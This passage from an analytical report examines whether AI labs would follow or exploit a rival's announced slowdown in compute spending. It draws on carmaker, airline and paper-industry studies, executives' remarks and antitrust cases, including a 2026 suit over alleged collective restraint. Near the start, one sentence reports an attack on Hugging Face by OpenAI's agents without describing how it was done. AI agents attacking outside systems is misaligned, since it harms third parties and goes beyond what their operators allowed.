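Carmakers adjusted their plans and output in the same direction as their rivals' announced plans. If Ford raised its first plan for a month by 1,000 cars, General Motors (GM) raised its next plan by about 196. If GM raised its plan a month ahead by 1,000, Ford built about 86 more cars. The same estimates imply that a lower plan led rivals to build fewer, though Doyle and Snyder did not separately test whether companies reacted the same way to cuts as to increases.

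Rivals took advantage of strikes by building more cars. If a strike cut Ford's output by 100,000 cars in a month, GM built about 33,000 more than it had planned. Doyle and Snyder's explanation is that a production plan reveals something about demand for everyone's cars, whereas a strike reveals only that one company is in trouble. They could not rule out collusion among the car makers.

This difference creates a problem for a lab that wants to prove it is holding back for safety. If it cuts its orders and blames weak demand, rivals may worry about their own customers and cut too. But if it proves that it has plenty of customers and is choosing to hold back, it looks more like a car maker on strike, and rivals may try to take those customers.

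A safety problem that rivals probably share could have the opposite effect. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was evidence about the risks of other labs' models, and Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI or acting for its own reasons.

### Paper companies' abandoned expansions

Christensen and Caves (1997), in *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, studied why companies in 11 North American industries abandoned expansions they had announced. In markets with many competitors, a company was more likely to drop its project after rivals unexpectedly announced their own. But in concentrated markets, according to Doyle and Snyder, a rival's announcement made companies more likely to keep building.

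This research covers announced growth, so it gives only indirect evidence about announced restraint. If one company's expansion discourages others, its withdrawal should leave them more room, and they would probably take advantage of it. But if expansion makes rivals hold on to their own projects, withdrawal might ease the pressure on them to do so. Frontier AI is concentrated, which favors the second, more hopeful possibility, but nobody has shown that withdrawal has the opposite effect of expansion.

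| Industry | What rivals learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | All legacy carriers on the route discussed discipline | Followed: 2.02% fewer seats |
| Airlines | Only one discussed it | Did not follow: 1.72% more seats |
| Cars | A competitor lowered its production plan | Followed, if cuts work like increases |
| Cars | A competitor had a strike | Exploited it |
| Paper, many competitors | A competitor announced an expansion | Became more likely to drop their own projects |
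| Paper, few competitors | A competitor announced an expansion | Became less likely to drop their own projects |

### What is different about AI

Frontier AI resembles the airline industry in two ways that make it easier for companies to follow a rival's spending cut. A few companies do most of the spending, so each can watch all the others. The publicly listed companies also hold earnings calls every quarter, often within days of one another, so a company that announced a cut would soon learn whether others had matched it.

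The chip shortage makes it easier to exploit a rival's restraint. GM had to find spare workers and parts to replace a third of Ford's lost cars, but a lab can get the chips a rival cancels by taking its place in the queue. Other frontier companies did much the same with the data center capacity that Microsoft released in 2025.

Suppose two labs each plan to add 1 million chips, and one cuts its plan by 100,000. The two responses in the table come from Doyle and Snyder's estimates for GM and are only illustrative.

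| Rival's response | Rival adds | Both labs add | Rival's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, as GM followed Ford's plans | 980,000 | 1,880,000 | 80,000 |
| Does nothing | 1,000,000 | 1,900,000 | 100,000 |
| Exploits the cut, as GM exploited Ford's strikes | 1,033,000 | 1,933,000 | 133,000 |
| Takes every released chip | 1,100,000 | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |

In the last case, the restrained lab has fallen behind without slowing the frontier. It could avoid this by reselling its capacity to a buyer that doesn't train frontier models, as the imaginary Lab X did. But if that buyer canceled its own chip order, the rival could take those chips.

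The reward for leading is also larger in AI. An airline that adds seats while others hold back earns more from tickets for a while, but a lab that gets ahead might win customers for years. Its lead could also grow if its models speed up its research.

Whether a lab follows depends on this reward and on how strongly it believes the other lab has slowed. Suppose matching a rival's slowdown would cost a lab $10 billion in lost business. Matching reduces the risk of disaster by an amount the lab values at $15 billion if the rival has really slowed, but achieves nothing if the rival is bluffing. The lab should match only if it is more than 67% sure the restraint is real. In the earlier invented example, a canceled order with a penalty and a stated reason raised the probability to 61%, slightly below that threshold.

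If the reward for leading raised the cost of matching to $20 billion, the rival would not match the restraint even if it were certain that the restraint was real. It would then mainly treat better evidence of restraint as a sign that it had a good opportunity to get ahead.

### Executives on the risk of investing too little

AI executives have often said that they fear falling behind more than they fear wasting money. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the company's July 2024 earnings call that underinvesting was a much greater risk for it than overinvesting. That month Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Bloomberg that companies might be building too much, but that being behind would leave them out of position for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate,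 but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk.

These remarks are partly a defense of large budgets to investors, but they still suggest that Alphabet and Meta would be reluctant to match another company's cut. Amodei is a partial exception because he has accepted spending less than some competitors, though he gave the risk of bankruptcy as his reason.

In July 2026, senior staff at several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

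On 12 September, the day Amodei published his proposals, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported them. This was closer to the airline pattern, in which competitors make public statements at the same time. No spending cuts followed, and in October Alphabet repeated that its capex would rise significantly in 2027. The comparison with airlines is loose, however, because Amodei's proposals don't necessarily require smaller budgets.

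### When a public statement invites collusion

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. A company that reads a rival's forecast and independently decides to spend less does not break this law, even if its cut matches the rival's. But a court may treat public statements as evidence of an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against an invitation to collude, even if nobody accepts it.

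The FTC's best-known case about an earnings call involved Valassis, one of two main publishers of the coupon booklets in US newspapers. In July 2004, its chief executive opened a call with a plan to end a price war with the other publisher, News America. Valassis would stop undercutting News America's prices to win its customers, but would resume the price war if News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The FTC argued that investors did not need that much detail and that the plan was really meant for News America. Valassis settled in 2006, so no court ruled on the FTC's claim.

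Airline passengers have had mixed results with similar arguments. In October 2008 AirTran's chief executive told analysts that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but would rather follow its main competitor, Delta, than lead. Both airlines introduced the fee within weeks. Passengers sued, and a federal court ruled for the airlines in 2017 because the evidence was consistent with independent decisions. Passengers also sued American, Delta, Southwest and United in 2015 over capacity discipline. American settled for $45 million and Southwest for $15 million, and in 2023 a judge allowed the claims against Delta and United to continue.

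A lab that says it will slow down only if others do makes a statement much like AirTran's. If it also names the amount it will cut and threatens to speed up again unless rivals respond, it comes closer to Valassis. The safest announcement describes what the company has already decided to do regardless of its competitors, but rivals can also exploit that kind of restraint with the least risk.

Doyle and Snyder point out that reliable figures for past production can help companies collude, because they reveal who has broken the agreement. An audited account of computing by use, such as Lab X's, would let rivals confirm that a lab had slowed, which would help them enforce any secret agreement to limit output. A lab would be safer if it could show that it published the figures for investors or regulators and had not arranged the format with its competitors.

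### The safety defense

Safety is a weak defense for an agreement whose main effect is to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their association was right to forbid competitive bidding because it would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. An agreement about the pace of research can also count as a restraint of trade, since the US government sued the big car makers in 1969 for agreeing to delay developing pollution controls.

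Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the legality of an agreement to limit output depends largely on which of two tests a court applies. Courts condemn a "naked" limit, one that isn't part of a legitimate joint project, without examining its effects, and a safety motive probably wouldn't save it. If the limit is part of such a project, they weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm suggests that labs would be much safer legally if they invested jointly in safety research and each chose its own timetable, but that kind of agreement would not by itself slow any of them down.

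A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026 may be the first test of these questions in court. Four subscribers to AI services accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow development, which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable. Much of their case relies on the public exchange of 12 September. Huamani reports that they object only to what they call "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down on its own. In that exchange, the executives supported a similar idea, but to win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement.

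Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

US officials have been skeptical of an antitrust waiver for AI labs. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could protect them from new competitors (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already leaves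 room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. Two former Biden administration officials, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*).

Their confidence applies more clearly to sharing technical warnings than to slowing down. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement by the FTC and the Justice Department that companies could usually share information about cyber threats. As Mondaq notes, that statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreement to slow AI was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

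The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust suits. Courts must weigh the benefits of qualifying projects, and companies that register them face smaller damages if they lose. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for an agreement on pacing, so labs might need a new law. Without one, they can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The Department is reportedly considering new guidance, but neither that guidance nor a favorable reply would stop subscribers from suing.
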